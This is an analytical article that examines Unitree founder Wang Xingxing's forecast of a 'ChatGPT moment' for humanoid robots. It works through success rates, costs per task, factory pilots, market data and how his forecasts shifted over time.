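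Figures for China's share are also easy to confuse because some count robots by buyer and others by maker. The 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is the share that went to buyers in China, according to TMTPost's reading of IDC. The 97% in TechRepublic's headline is the share that Chinese companies made.

This does little to change the answer about Wang's forecast. In Counterpoint's breakdown, fewer than one in five humanoids went to a factory or warehouse, although TechRepublic introduced the figures by writing that humanoids "are starting to clock in for work".

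### What 80% means in daily use

Over 10,000 attempts, a robot with an 80% success rate fails 2,000 times on average, one with a 99% rate fails 100 times, and one with a 99.99% rate fails once.

Chores with several steps are harder. If all ten steps of a chore must work, each needs a success rate of about 97.8% for the chore to succeed 80% of the time (0.978^10 ≈ 0.8). At 99% per step, a ten-step chore succeeds about 90% of the time and a 100-step chore only about 37%.

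This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the chore. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again does far better. If it succeeds at each step 97.8% of the time and can retry each step once, it would complete the ten-step chore 99.5% of the time, provided the second try is as likely to succeed as the first. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than getting each step right the first time, although some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone.

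Ma Yecheng, Dyna's chief scientist, told the July forum in Shanghai that a model with a low success rate has little commercial value. According to Dong Jing, one Dyna robot folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours without human help. The robot was reliable but slow, averaging about 108 seconds per napkin.

Factories want both reliability and speed. Wei Yingzi (2026) reports in *WAIC观察｜从展台到产线，具身智能还差几步* that Liu Min, who runs Bosch's robotics business in China, set a target of six seconds per operation and more than 99% accuracy. A Chinese government template for humanoid trials has a sample entry for plugging high-voltage test cables into battery packs. Its targets are 99% success, at most 15 seconds per operation, a position error of no more than 0.5 mm, and at least 98% accuracy in recognising parts. A robot with 98% recognition accuracy would have to look at some connectors again to reach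 99% success.

### AgiBot's production line

AgiBot has reported the highest success rate in a real factory. Over six days, eight of its G2 robots carried out 64,828 operations on a consumer electronics line in Nanchang with a 99.99% success rate, according to an industry report cited by Xinhua. That means six or seven failures, and the rate is well above what Liu asked for.

The robots' speed was less impressive. The test lasted a little over 64 hours, so if all eight robots worked throughout, each averaged one operation every 28 seconds. Wei writes that the robots had already been running on that line for three or four months. The 99.99% is the result of adjusting them over that time to one factory's products, fixtures and lighting.

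A simulation test by researchers at Fudan University, described by TMTPost, shows how narrow such a skill can be. The leading models completed at least 94% of tasks under normal conditions, but most completed less than 30% when the researchers changed details such as the camera position, lighting and layout. AgiBot's robots weren't part of that test, but the Nanchang result doesn't show that they would work in a different factory, let alone in the unfamiliar places in Wang's threshold.

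Other factories are further behind. Xiaomi's humanoid raised its success rate at one workstation from about 90% in March to 98% in July, according to TrendForce's *Unitree Sees Embodied AI ‘ChatGPT Moment’ in 2–3 Years at Earliest* (2026). That is quick progress, though the last few failures are usually the hardest to remove. Zheng Zhongbin, a CAICT specialist, told Xinhua that a factory needs a robot to meet the standard even in the worst conditions, while demonstrations show it at its best.

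### The cost of one successful task

A buyer can compare a robot with a worker by calculating the cost of each successful task:

cost per success = (yearly cost of owning and running the robot + yearly cost of human help) ÷ successful tasks per year

According to TMTPost, operating and maintaining one humanoid costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, well above the labour cost of most jobs. The robot itself may make up only 40–60% of the total cost of ownership. The buyer also has to pay for workplace changes, links to existing equipment, data collection, model training, maintenance staff and downtime.

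These figures probably describe a large industrial humanoid in an early project. If the yearly figure includes the purchase price, three years would cost 1.5 to 2.1 million yuan, of which the robot would account for 600,000 to 1.26 million. Unitree's humanoids sold for an average of 166,400 yuan in 2025.

Suppose a robot costs 600,000 yuan a year and makes 200,000 attempts at a one-minute task. Each failure takes a worker five minutes to fix. The worker costs the employer an assumed 60 yuan an hour, or 120,000 yuan for a 2,000-hour year, so doing the task by hand would cost one yuan.

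| Success rate | Failures a year | Cost of human help | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40,000 | 200,000 yuan | 5.00 yuan |
| 99% | 2,000 | 10,000 yuan | 3.08 yuan |
| 99.99% | 20 | 100 yuan | 3.00 yuan |

At an 80% success rate, even a free robot would lose money, because the human help alone would cost 1.25 yuan per successful task, more than paying the worker to do it. At 99%, the robot's yearly cost would have to fall to about 188,000 yuan to match the worker.

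Raising reliability from 99% to 99.99% saves only 0.08 yuan here, because five minutes of help costs little. If each failure stopped a production line and cost 500 yuan, the cost per success would be 8.08 yuan at 99% and 3.05 yuan at 99.99%. Factories that ask for very high reliability are often paying to avoid such stoppages.

Failures matter much less in long chores. If tidying a room takes a person half an hour, 100 rooms take 50 hours. A robot that succeeds in 80 rooms and needs five minutes of help in each of the other 20 takes only 100 minutes of a person's time. A robot at Wang's threshold could well be sold for this sort of work if it were cheap and safe enough. Oddly, an 80% success rate would be most useful in homes, which Wang expects to adopt robots last.

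#### Working hours and wages

A pilot at BMW shows how much working hours matter. Two Figure 02 humanoids, made by the American start-up Figure, ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded over 90,000 metal parts, TMTPost reports. Together they worked 114 hours a month, compared with 174 for one full-time worker.

TMTPost gives an industry estimate that each robot costs $200,000 to $300,000 and lasts two to three years. Over three years at the pilot's pace, the hardware alone would cost $1.36 to $2.04 per part. A worker paid $30 an hour who was no faster than the robots would cost $0.42 per part. If each robot had worked a full-time worker's hours, the hardware cost would have fallen to between $0.44 and $0.67 per part. These figures exclude the cost of the Figure engineers who stayed on site to keep the robots running.

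Robots can work longer than people, which partly makes up for being slow. Zhou Jian, chairman of the humanoid maker UBTECH, said in August that its industrial robots had gone from about 45% of a worker's efficiency in late 2025 to 60%, and had reached 80% in some settings. These are UBTECH's own figures, for carefully prepared handling and sorting jobs. At 60%, a robot working 20 hours a day would do 12 hours of human work, or one and a half shifts.

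At the Chinese labour cost assumed above, that work is worth 180,000 yuan a year, far less than TMTPost's estimate of a humanoid's yearly cost. At $30 an hour, it is worth $90,000, or about 620,000 yuan, which is within the estimated range. American factories might find humanoids worthwhile before Chinese ones, although they would also have to pay their technicians more.

Tang Kai of the courier company SF Express agreed that the bar is lower abroad, at a round table reported by TMTPost at the end of November. He would accept a robot for large-scale use if it cost as much as three to five years of the job it replaced. At 120,000 yuan a year per worker, that is 360,000 to 600,000 yuan, roughly what TMTPost expects a humanoid to cost in a single year.

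Setting up robots at a second site can take almost as much effort as at the first. Sun Li, chief technology officer of TCL Industries, said that a second factory had different vibrations, computer systems and old machines, so his engineers had to adapt the robots again. He considered training the model the smallest part of the work. A better general model would help with some of this, but someone would still have to connect the robots to old equipment, such as a twenty-year-old conveyor.

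### Wear and safety

Tang's other complaint was that humanoids wear out too quickly. He said no maker could supply one that could do the same job around the clock for a long time. This is hard to reconcile with AgiBot's months of running robots on a 24-hour line, unless its engineers often repaired or replaced them.

At one operation every 15 seconds for 20 hours a day, a robot does about 1.75 million operations a year, and some joints move several times in each. A useful durability test would need to put a joint through millions of movements under a realistic load, ideally with impacts. Each robot in AgiBot's six-day test did about 8,100 operations, less than two days' work at that pace. That is enough to measure success rates but not to learn much about wear.

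Buyers have few common standards to rely on. Yang Pengyue (2026) of China Electronics News reports that an industry ministry committee published a plan for China's humanoid standards in February 2026 and was still studying the framework for safety standards in July. Jiao Jichao, a vice-president of UBTECH, said in August that the industry still had no complete system for keeping quality consistent across more than 10,000 robots.

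Zhang Zhengyou of Tencent told reporters in July that a household robot's design and intelligence must guarantee complete safety, whereas industrial robots can start work before they are perfect. A household robot that performs 1,000 actions a day, 99.99% of them safely, would do something unsafe every ten days on average. Most of these incidents might be trivial, but parents would not leave such a robot alone with a toddler.

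Gu Ying of the carmaker Geely told the November round table that a robot presenting cars to customers had scratched one, and that humanoids could slip on wet showroom floors. IThome reports that the first humanoids sold to households are mostly small, cheap models for teaching children and keeping people company. These do little physical work, so they avoid many of these risks.

### Rental prices, resale prices and repeat orders

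After Unitree's robots danced on China's New Year television gala in 2025, renting one cost as much as 30,000 yuan a day, according to TMTPost. CAICT's October report, which TMTPost cites, puts the usual price for performances at about 20,000 yuan in early 2025 and a few thousand in 2026, a fall of 80–90%. Many machines now work fewer than ten days a month.

At 20,000 yuan a day, rent would have covered the average price of a Unitree robot in nine days. At 2,000 yuan a day and ten days a month, it takes more than eight months, not counting transport, repairs and an operator's wages. Renting could still be a decent business if the robot kept its value, but prototypes that cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan in 2024 and 2025 now sell second-hand for 30,000 to 60,000. Those are old engineering models, and a current G1 may hold its value better.

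Prices have fallen even though demand has not. China's state broadcaster expected the country's robot rental market to exceed 10 billion yuan in 2026, more than ten times its size in 2025. TMTPost attributes the lower prices to lost novelty: customers paid for rarity, and dancing robots are no longer rare. A robot that did useful work would keep earning money as it became common, because its price would depend on the labour it saved.

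Repeat orders are a better sign of that than shipments, because a first purchase may be only a test. Zhou said in August that UBTECH's main customers had bought again, but management acknowledged that these were trial orders of a few dozen robots for a single site. Counterpoint reports that UBTECH has nevertheless raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its industrial humanoid, from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. To reach that target, UBTECH would need many more orders of a few dozen robots, or much bigger orders.

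Zheng Xiaodan of the online retailer JD.com told China Securities Journal that the company had more than 3,600 warehouses with plenty of work for robots, but that the robots still had to become faster and more accurate. At the same trade show, a pair of robotic arms with simple grippers sorted up to 1,816 mixed parcels an hour, or about one every two seconds. A humanoid would have to compete with machines like that as well as with people.

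JRJ's *中国信息通信研究院人工智能研究所等发布报告，2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量超2.2万台* (2026) relays the findings of CAICT's October report that the industry has no sustainable commercial model yet and that the first wave of company failures will be over within two to three years. That is also the slow end of Wang's forecast for a breakthrough, so some makers could run out of money just before it comes.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla can take a different route with its humanoid, Optimus, by putting the robots to work in its own factories before it has to persuade anyone to buy one. If they make mistakes there, Tesla loses money but doesn't lose customers. It can also decide for itself how much human help is acceptable.

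Tesla has so far built far fewer robots than the Chinese leaders. China Electronics News (2026) reports that its trial production had not reached 1,000 by the third quarter of 2025, and that the leading foreign makers used their robots mostly for internal tests. The research firm Omdia put Tesla's 2025 shipments at a few hundred or fewer, against more than 5,000 each for AgiBot and Unitree (Fortune, 2026). Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of 16,000 installations, or up to 800 (Robotics & Automation News, 2026). The two estimates may differ on whether to count robots that never leave the company.

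Tesla ranked among Counterpoint's top five makers in 2025 but not in the first half of 2026, when Leju Robotics came fifth with 650 robots. By that count, Tesla shipped at most 650 in six months, less than a tenth of Unitree's total. Shipments are weak evidence of how well Optimus works. A few hundred robots doing real jobs would be stronger evidence than 7,000 in laboratories and shows, but neither Tesla nor Unitree has yet shown outside customers paying for humanoid labour on a large scale.

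### The case for selling performers first

Optimists reply that entertainment, guiding and education are real markets, and that sales in them pay for the production lines useful robots will need. Unitree is the best example. The average price of its humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 in 2025, while its shipments grew from a few hundred or fewer to more than 5,500 a year. It still had a company-wide gross margin of about 60% in 2025, and the money this young company makes from dancing robots lets it wait for better AI.

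Some of these uses are also becoming more demanding. In September AgiBot and the theme park operator Chimelong opened an attraction with more than 300 robots at over 100 spots, where they perform, guide visitors, sell things and help in a hotel. Xinhua argues that the attraction's value lies in showing whether robots can keep running as crowds and tasks change. If AgiBot publishes the results, a few months of operation should provide better evidence about breakdowns and maintenance than trade shows do.

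Larger volumes have already made robots cheaper. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 imply an average price of about $30,000, about 20% less than a year earlier, though part of the fall comes from a shift to smaller models. Another research firm, IDTechEx, did not expect the average to fall to about $37,000 until 2030, according to EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output*. It added that cheaper hardware is necessary but does not by itself give customers a reason to buy.

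The optimists are right about the robots' bodies, because show business has paid for motors, assembly lines and repair experience that working robots will also need. It has paid for much less progress in handling objects. Investors, who cover much of the rest, have become more careful. They put 31.3 billion yuan into Chinese embodied AI in August but only 4.9 billion in roughly the first half of October, TMTPost reports. Unitree can probably cope with less investment better than its unprofitable rivals.

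In April, IDC forecast shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, according to *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026), and by September it had raised this to more than 750,000. Shipments would have to almost double every year to reach that figure from the 50,000 Counterpoint predicts for 2026, and they would still be less than a tenth of the ten million a year that Wang associates with wide use. Counterpoint expects services and industry to overtake entertainment and research as the main sources of growth within five years.

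## How to read the 2027 forecast

Wang's forecast makes most sense as an early date for a technical threshold. He did not promise a ChatGPT moment in 2027. That year comes from his guess about GPT-7, a remark about tidying a room, and a range that runs to October 2029, of which only the first ten weeks fall in 2027. His own record points to 2028 more than to 2027.

### From years to dates

| What Wang said in October 2026 | Dates |
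|---|---|
| "One to two years", if fast | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| "Two to three years", if slow | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| GPT-7 might solve embodied AI | 2027, if OpenAI releases it then |
| A robot might tidy a room in an unfamiliar home | End of 2026 or during 2027, if fast |

If every day in the two-year range were equally likely, the chance of reaching the threshold before the end of 2027 would be about 10%. Counting only the fast case, it would be about 19%. Wang gave no probabilities, so these figures only show how little of his range falls in 2027. "By 2027" is even worse shorthand for his forecast, because it strictly means before 1 January 2027, ten weeks after the Hangzhou speech.

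The room-tidying remark commits Wang to very little. Caijing's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026) and GeekPark both include the qualifier "if fast", and none of the reports presents the remark as a promise. One video of a G1 tidying a stranger's living room would arguably fulfil it, even if the 80% threshold were still years away.

### Wang's forecasts since August 2025

Wang has been forecasting the ChatGPT moment for more than a year. Each range in the table starts from the day he gave it, or from the date it was reported if that is the only date available.

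| Date | Occasion | Forecast | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | 1–3 years if fast, 3–5 at most | August 2026 to August 2030 |
| November 2025 | Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | None | |
| March 2026 | Yabuli entrepreneurs' forum | None | |
| April 2026 | CGTN report | 2–3 years | April 2028 to April 2029 |
| July 2026 | Digital Silk Road forum, Xi'an | 2–3 years at the fastest | July 2028 to July 2029, or later |
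| 20 August 2026 | World Robot Conference, Beijing | 2–3 years if fast, 5–10 if slow | August 2028 to August 2029, or August 2031 to August 2036 |
| 12 October 2026 | Industry fair, Shanghai | 1–2 years if fast | October 2027 to October 2028 |
| 22 October 2026 | Unitree's conference, Hangzhou | 1–2 years if fast, 2–3 if slow | October 2027 to October 2029 |
| 5 November 2026 | Hongqiao forum, Shanghai | 1–2 years, for model-robot alignment only | November 2027 to November 2028 |

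The first row comes from an English text of the speech in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025). Other reports of his remarks at that conference gave different ranges. Liu and Qiao (2025), in *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years*, merged the fast and slow cases, while Zhang (2025), writing for TMTPost, opened with three to five years. tech360.tv quoted Wang as saying "in the next year or two, or maybe two to three years". If that quotation is accurate, he used almost the same words in August 2025 as in October 2026, so the expected date had slipped by 14 months.

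At the Hongqiao forum in November 2025, Wang mentioned 2026 and 2027 only to say that anyone who reached the goal in either year would lead the world, City News Service reported. In March 2026 he restated the threshold without giving a date, according to Ning's *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’* (2026). The spring and summer forecasts come from CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) and TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026).

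Between August 2025 and August 2026, Wang's earliest date moved two years later, from August 2026 to August 2028. By October 2026, it had come forward by ten months, and the end of his slow case had come forward by nearly seven years, from 2036 to 2029.

Wang gave GPT-6 as the reason. China Daily quotes him as saying that its launch had "greatly improved understanding across the embodied intelligence industry". That is a good reason to bring the fast case forward, but a weaker one to drop the slow case of five to ten years, which presumably allowed for handling objects to stay difficult. Unitree's painting and Go experiments hardly tested whether it will. Since the forecast moved so far after one model release, it could easily move again after the next.

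Every range in the table for the ChatGPT moment includes September 2028. The overlap is partly luck, because some ranges are wide, but autumn 2028 is a better single date to take from Wang than 2027.

Some articles published in October 2026 still repeat the August range. On 31 October, Electronic Engineering & Product World published a long account of the August speech in Beijing that mentions a wait of two to ten years. A reader who saw only the publication date might think Wang had changed his mind again nine days after Hangzhou. An article that mentions the World Robot Conference or "five or ten years" is probably about the August speech.

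### His record on other predictions

Wang's best-known technical judgement is his criticism of VLA models in August 2025, when he called them "relatively dumb", according to 36Kr's *Unitree’s founder disputes VLA consensus, backs video-trained models for robotics*. He preferred to have a model generate a video of a robot doing a task, which the robot then follows. Southern Metropolis Daily writes that the industry has increasingly taken up world models since then, so he was early. He also had some experience with such models. Unitree began working on them in early 2024, set the work aside for a while after disappointing results, and returned to it in 2025.

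His other claims that summer have held up less well. He told the 2025 conference that the industry worried too much about data and too little about model design. A year later he told the same conference that AI is basically driven by data, and that good data matters most. Liu and Qiao also quote him as saying that more money and people don't necessarily produce the best AI, and that small and medium-sized teams still had a chance. But by October 2026 he was placing his hopes in one of the world's largest AI companies.

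Unitree also released its own VLA in January 2026. Wang saw a weakness in the leading method before most people did, but he did not foresee that a general model such as Astra would make him more optimistic. His criticism is therefore decent evidence that he understands the technology but poor evidence that he can predict when a breakthrough will come.

Robots' running and fighting have improved at least as fast as Wang expected. In 2025 he told People's Daily that he had thought robot combat matches were one or two years away, but Unitree had managed them within months. In March 2026, Ning reports, he said robots could outrun Usain Bolt that year. By August a Unitree prototype had reached 12.65 metres per second, faster than any human has run. But Unitree specialises in this kind of movement, and a running robot does not have to handle unfamiliar objects.

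Wang was also late to humanoids. He told the 2025 conference that he had firmly opposed building them for years, and that Unitree started only after customers had placed orders and paid deposits for a product that did not exist. Having underestimated both humanoids and AI, he has an understandable reason to be more optimistic now, and he may be overcorrecting.

### A deadline for products

Wang's 2027 forecast was about a technical tipping point. Many readers will take it to mean that they can soon buy a robot that does the housework, but this is the least plausible reading, since he expects homes to adopt robots last. In the People's Daily interview, he said that robots would take longer to enter ordinary households because of ethical and safety concerns.

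According to The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026), Unitree had not published a target date for the household robot Wang described. By contrast, China Fund News' *宇树科技大涨，重返3200亿元市值* (2026) reports that Elon Musk expects deliveries of Tesla's Optimus to begin around the end of 2027, possibly as rentals. Wang has given no comparable date for a product.

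Even investors who believe Wang expect little from 2027. After the Hangzhou conference, JPMorgan's analysts raised their forecasts of Unitree's humanoid sales, as Wallstreetcn reported:

| Year | Earlier forecast | New forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14,163 | 14,163 | None |
| 2027 | 26,226 | 31,701 | +21% |
| 2028 | 41,552 | 111,554 | +168% |

Almost all the increase comes in 2028 or later. The 2028 figure may also be more than Unitree can build. Its new factory will add capacity for 75,000 humanoids once it is fully running, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of a UBS report. With roughly 14,000 from its existing lines, that would bring total capacity to about 89,000.

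If Wang's five-to-ten-year adoption delay applies to robots, everyday use could come as late as 2039 under his October range, or 2046 under his slow case from August.

### An early date for a technical threshold

This reading fits his words best. In both October speeches he described a change in what AI can do, qualified his shortest timelines with "if fast", and then explained what still did not work. CNA's *China's Unitree Robotics shares surge over 60% in less than two weeks* (2026) reported that Unitree warned investors about humanoids' commercial prospects that same month. The warning also fits this reading, because a laboratory breakthrough by 2028 could still be followed by years of weak sales.

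Wang's fast case assumes things go well, so its first month, October 2027, is close to the best outcome he considers realistic. People who quote that month as his central expectation make him sound bolder than he was.

Wang He, founder of the robot maker Galbot, also expects a threshold of this kind. He told the August conference that he expected robots to be able to do 70–80% of everyday tasks without special training by 2028. The Next Web asked whether the two founders had reached nearly the same percentages through engineering judgement or were repeating a talking point. The talking point is at least as likely an explanation, since neither founder had published a test behind the number.

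### Advocacy by the head of a listed company

Wang also has a lot to gain from optimism. Unitree sold its shares at 150.8 yuan each, and the price has since risen and fallen sharply. The table combines reported prices with estimates calculated from percentage changes and market value.

| Date | What happened | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August | First day of trading, up 460% | About 844 yuan |
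| 20 August | Wang gives the two-to-ten-year range, shares fall about 19% | About 680 yuan |
| 23 October | Day after the Hangzhou speech | 624 yuan |
| 26 October | First trading day after JPMorgan's upgrade, up more than 18% at one point | Over 700 yuan |
| 10 November | Market value reaches 323.4 billion yuan | About 800 yuan |

By 27 October the shares had risen more than 60% in less than two weeks. Dong Jing attributed the rally in robot shares mainly to the earlier date for a physical AI breakthrough, and cited Wang's remarks as the source of that date. Other news also helped, including a rival's announcement that it had built its 5,000th personal robot. On 10 November the news was Musk's timetable for Optimus.

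JPMorgan's change of mind shows that a forecast can affect how analysts value a company. The bank had wanted proof that Unitree could create value in robot "brains", and it remained cautious after visiting the Shanghai fair because orders came mainly from research, developer platforms and small pilots. On 25 October it raised its rating by two steps, from "underweight" to "overweight", and its target price from 300 yuan to 995. Wallstreetcn reports that the analysts cited Wang's shorter timetable. China Fund News adds that they were also impressed by the technology on show in Hangzhou and by how quickly Unitree had launched the H2-X.

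The new target depends heavily on that timetable. JPMorgan values Unitree at 30 times its 2028 revenue, which the bank expects to be 13.4 billion yuan. In August, UBS expected 6.4 billion yuan for the same year. Applying the same multiple to UBS's figure would give a share price of about 475 yuan, less than half of JPMorgan's target. According to STAR Market Daily, JPMorgan raised its target again in November.

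The rally isn't independent support for Wang's forecast, because the forecast helped cause it. JPMorgan's analysts still want Unitree to show repeat orders, reliable handling of objects, safety and an ability to make money from its partners.

Unitree's strategy gives Wang another motive, because a company that makes robot bodies would benefit from cheap brains made by others. GeekPark's writer describes his belief in AI as almost compulsory for a company in that position. His audience in Hangzhou also included the start-ups Unitree wanted to recruit, and few of them would build products for a robot whose brain was ten years away.

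But Wang did not talk up the shares when attention was greatest. On 20 August, the day after the listing, he told the Beijing conference that the breakthrough might take five to ten years. *Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, a Reuters report by Baptista, Park and Chen, also quotes him as saying that Unitree was "lagging behind" in putting physical AI to practical use. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that Wang had been "notably sober" given the mood. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from ‘ChatGPT moment’* that the outlook had become more cautious since 2025, when Wang's upper limit was five years.

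Wang sounded hopeful in spring, but the July report included the words "at the fastest", which suggests he had a slower case in mind even before the listing. He sounded more careful once the company had its 6.1 billion yuan from the listing, and a cynic could say that it then had little to lose by being cautious. He sounded hopeful again when he needed partners, though the release of GPT-6 Astra in September is a simpler explanation for that change.

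Unitree's spending also suggests that Wang believes what he says. According to the UBS report, about 39% of the money raised in the listing will go to AI models and core algorithms, and research spending in the first half of 2026 was 150% higher than a year earlier. The increase reduced the company's profit margin. The AI company DeepSeek bought about 141 million yuan of shares in the listing and agreed to hold them for three years, until August 2029, close to the end of Wang's range. These commitments are better evidence of sincerity than a speech, though the sums are small relative to Unitree's market value.

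Wang can be sincere and still have a stake in the answer. His incentives probably influence which possibilities he emphasises, and they are a good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but they aren't evidence of whether a robot will be able to load a dishwasher in 2028.

### What the 80% threshold leaves open

The target has changed since 2025. Liu and Qiao reported that a robot would meet the earlier target by handing a bottle of water to one person in a large group, in an unfamiliar place. That single task is far easier than most household chores. The later 80% versions are much more demanding, so Wang's October forecast is bolder than his August 2025 one, even where the number of years is the same.

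The target may have become easier again between August and October 2026. In August, China Science Daily reported it as completing about 80% of everyday tasks in *any* unfamiliar environment. In October, Caijing reported it as completing about 80% of the "main" tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar places. In a home with 20 chores, ten of which count as main ones, a robot could meet the October standard by doing eight of the 20. Reporters may have introduced these differences, but if Wang changed the wording, part of the faster timetable comes from an easier target.

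The overall success rate of 64% is a minimum, which assumes that the robot fails every task in the remaining fifth of homes. If it narrowly missed the target in those homes, it would average almost 80% overall.

A second attempt would help only one of the two robots that "80% of tasks" could describe:

| | Four chores in five, always | Every chore, four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| Success at first try | 80% | 80% |
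| Success with one retry | 80% | 96% |
| What the owner has to do | Always the same chores | Check everything |

The retry figure assumes that a failure does no damage and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. So the second robot is better for tidying toys, but the first is better for carrying glasses, if it can carry them.

How often each chore comes up also matters. If dishes make up half of a family's requests and the first robot cannot wash them, it fails half of those requests even though it can do 80% of the chores.

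### A fair test

A test could settle most of this in advance. An outside organisation would choose 50 homes that neither the robot nor its developers had seen, and draw ten chores for each home from a published list of common chores. The robot would get one spoken instruction per chore, a time limit, no practice and no remote operator. It would pass a home by completing at least eight chores at the first attempt, and meet the threshold by passing at least 40 homes.

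If two of the ten chores in each home were ones the first robot cannot do, it would pass all 50 homes. The second robot, with a success rate of 80%, would pass only about 68%, because bad luck would often leave it with just six or seven chores done. It would need a success rate of about 84% to pass 80% of homes on average.

Repeating each chore five times would show which kind of robot it was. If the second robot can do a chore 80% of the time, it would fail five times in a row only about once in 3,000 cases, so five failures would almost certainly mean that the robot could not do the chore. At ten minutes each, the 2,500 attempts would take five robots working eight hours a day about ten and a half days. Nguyen and colleagues ran more than twice as many paired comparisons at their 124 sites, so a test of this size is practical.

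Testing a robot in 50 homes would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If it passed in 40, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate would run from about 67% to 89%. The robot would have to pass in at least 46 homes for the whole interval to be above 80%. With 400 passes in 500 homes, the interval would narrow to between 76% and 83%, but few companies would pay for a test that large.

A company that passed 40 of 50 homes could therefore announce the ChatGPT moment, and a sceptic could reasonably reply that its robot was still well short. Fast progress would soon settle that argument. If pass rates in homes rose at even a quarter of the recent pace on the Ember-0 test, they would gain about 11 points in four months, as much as the uncertainty on either side of the result. A dispute over which chores belong on the list could last much longer.
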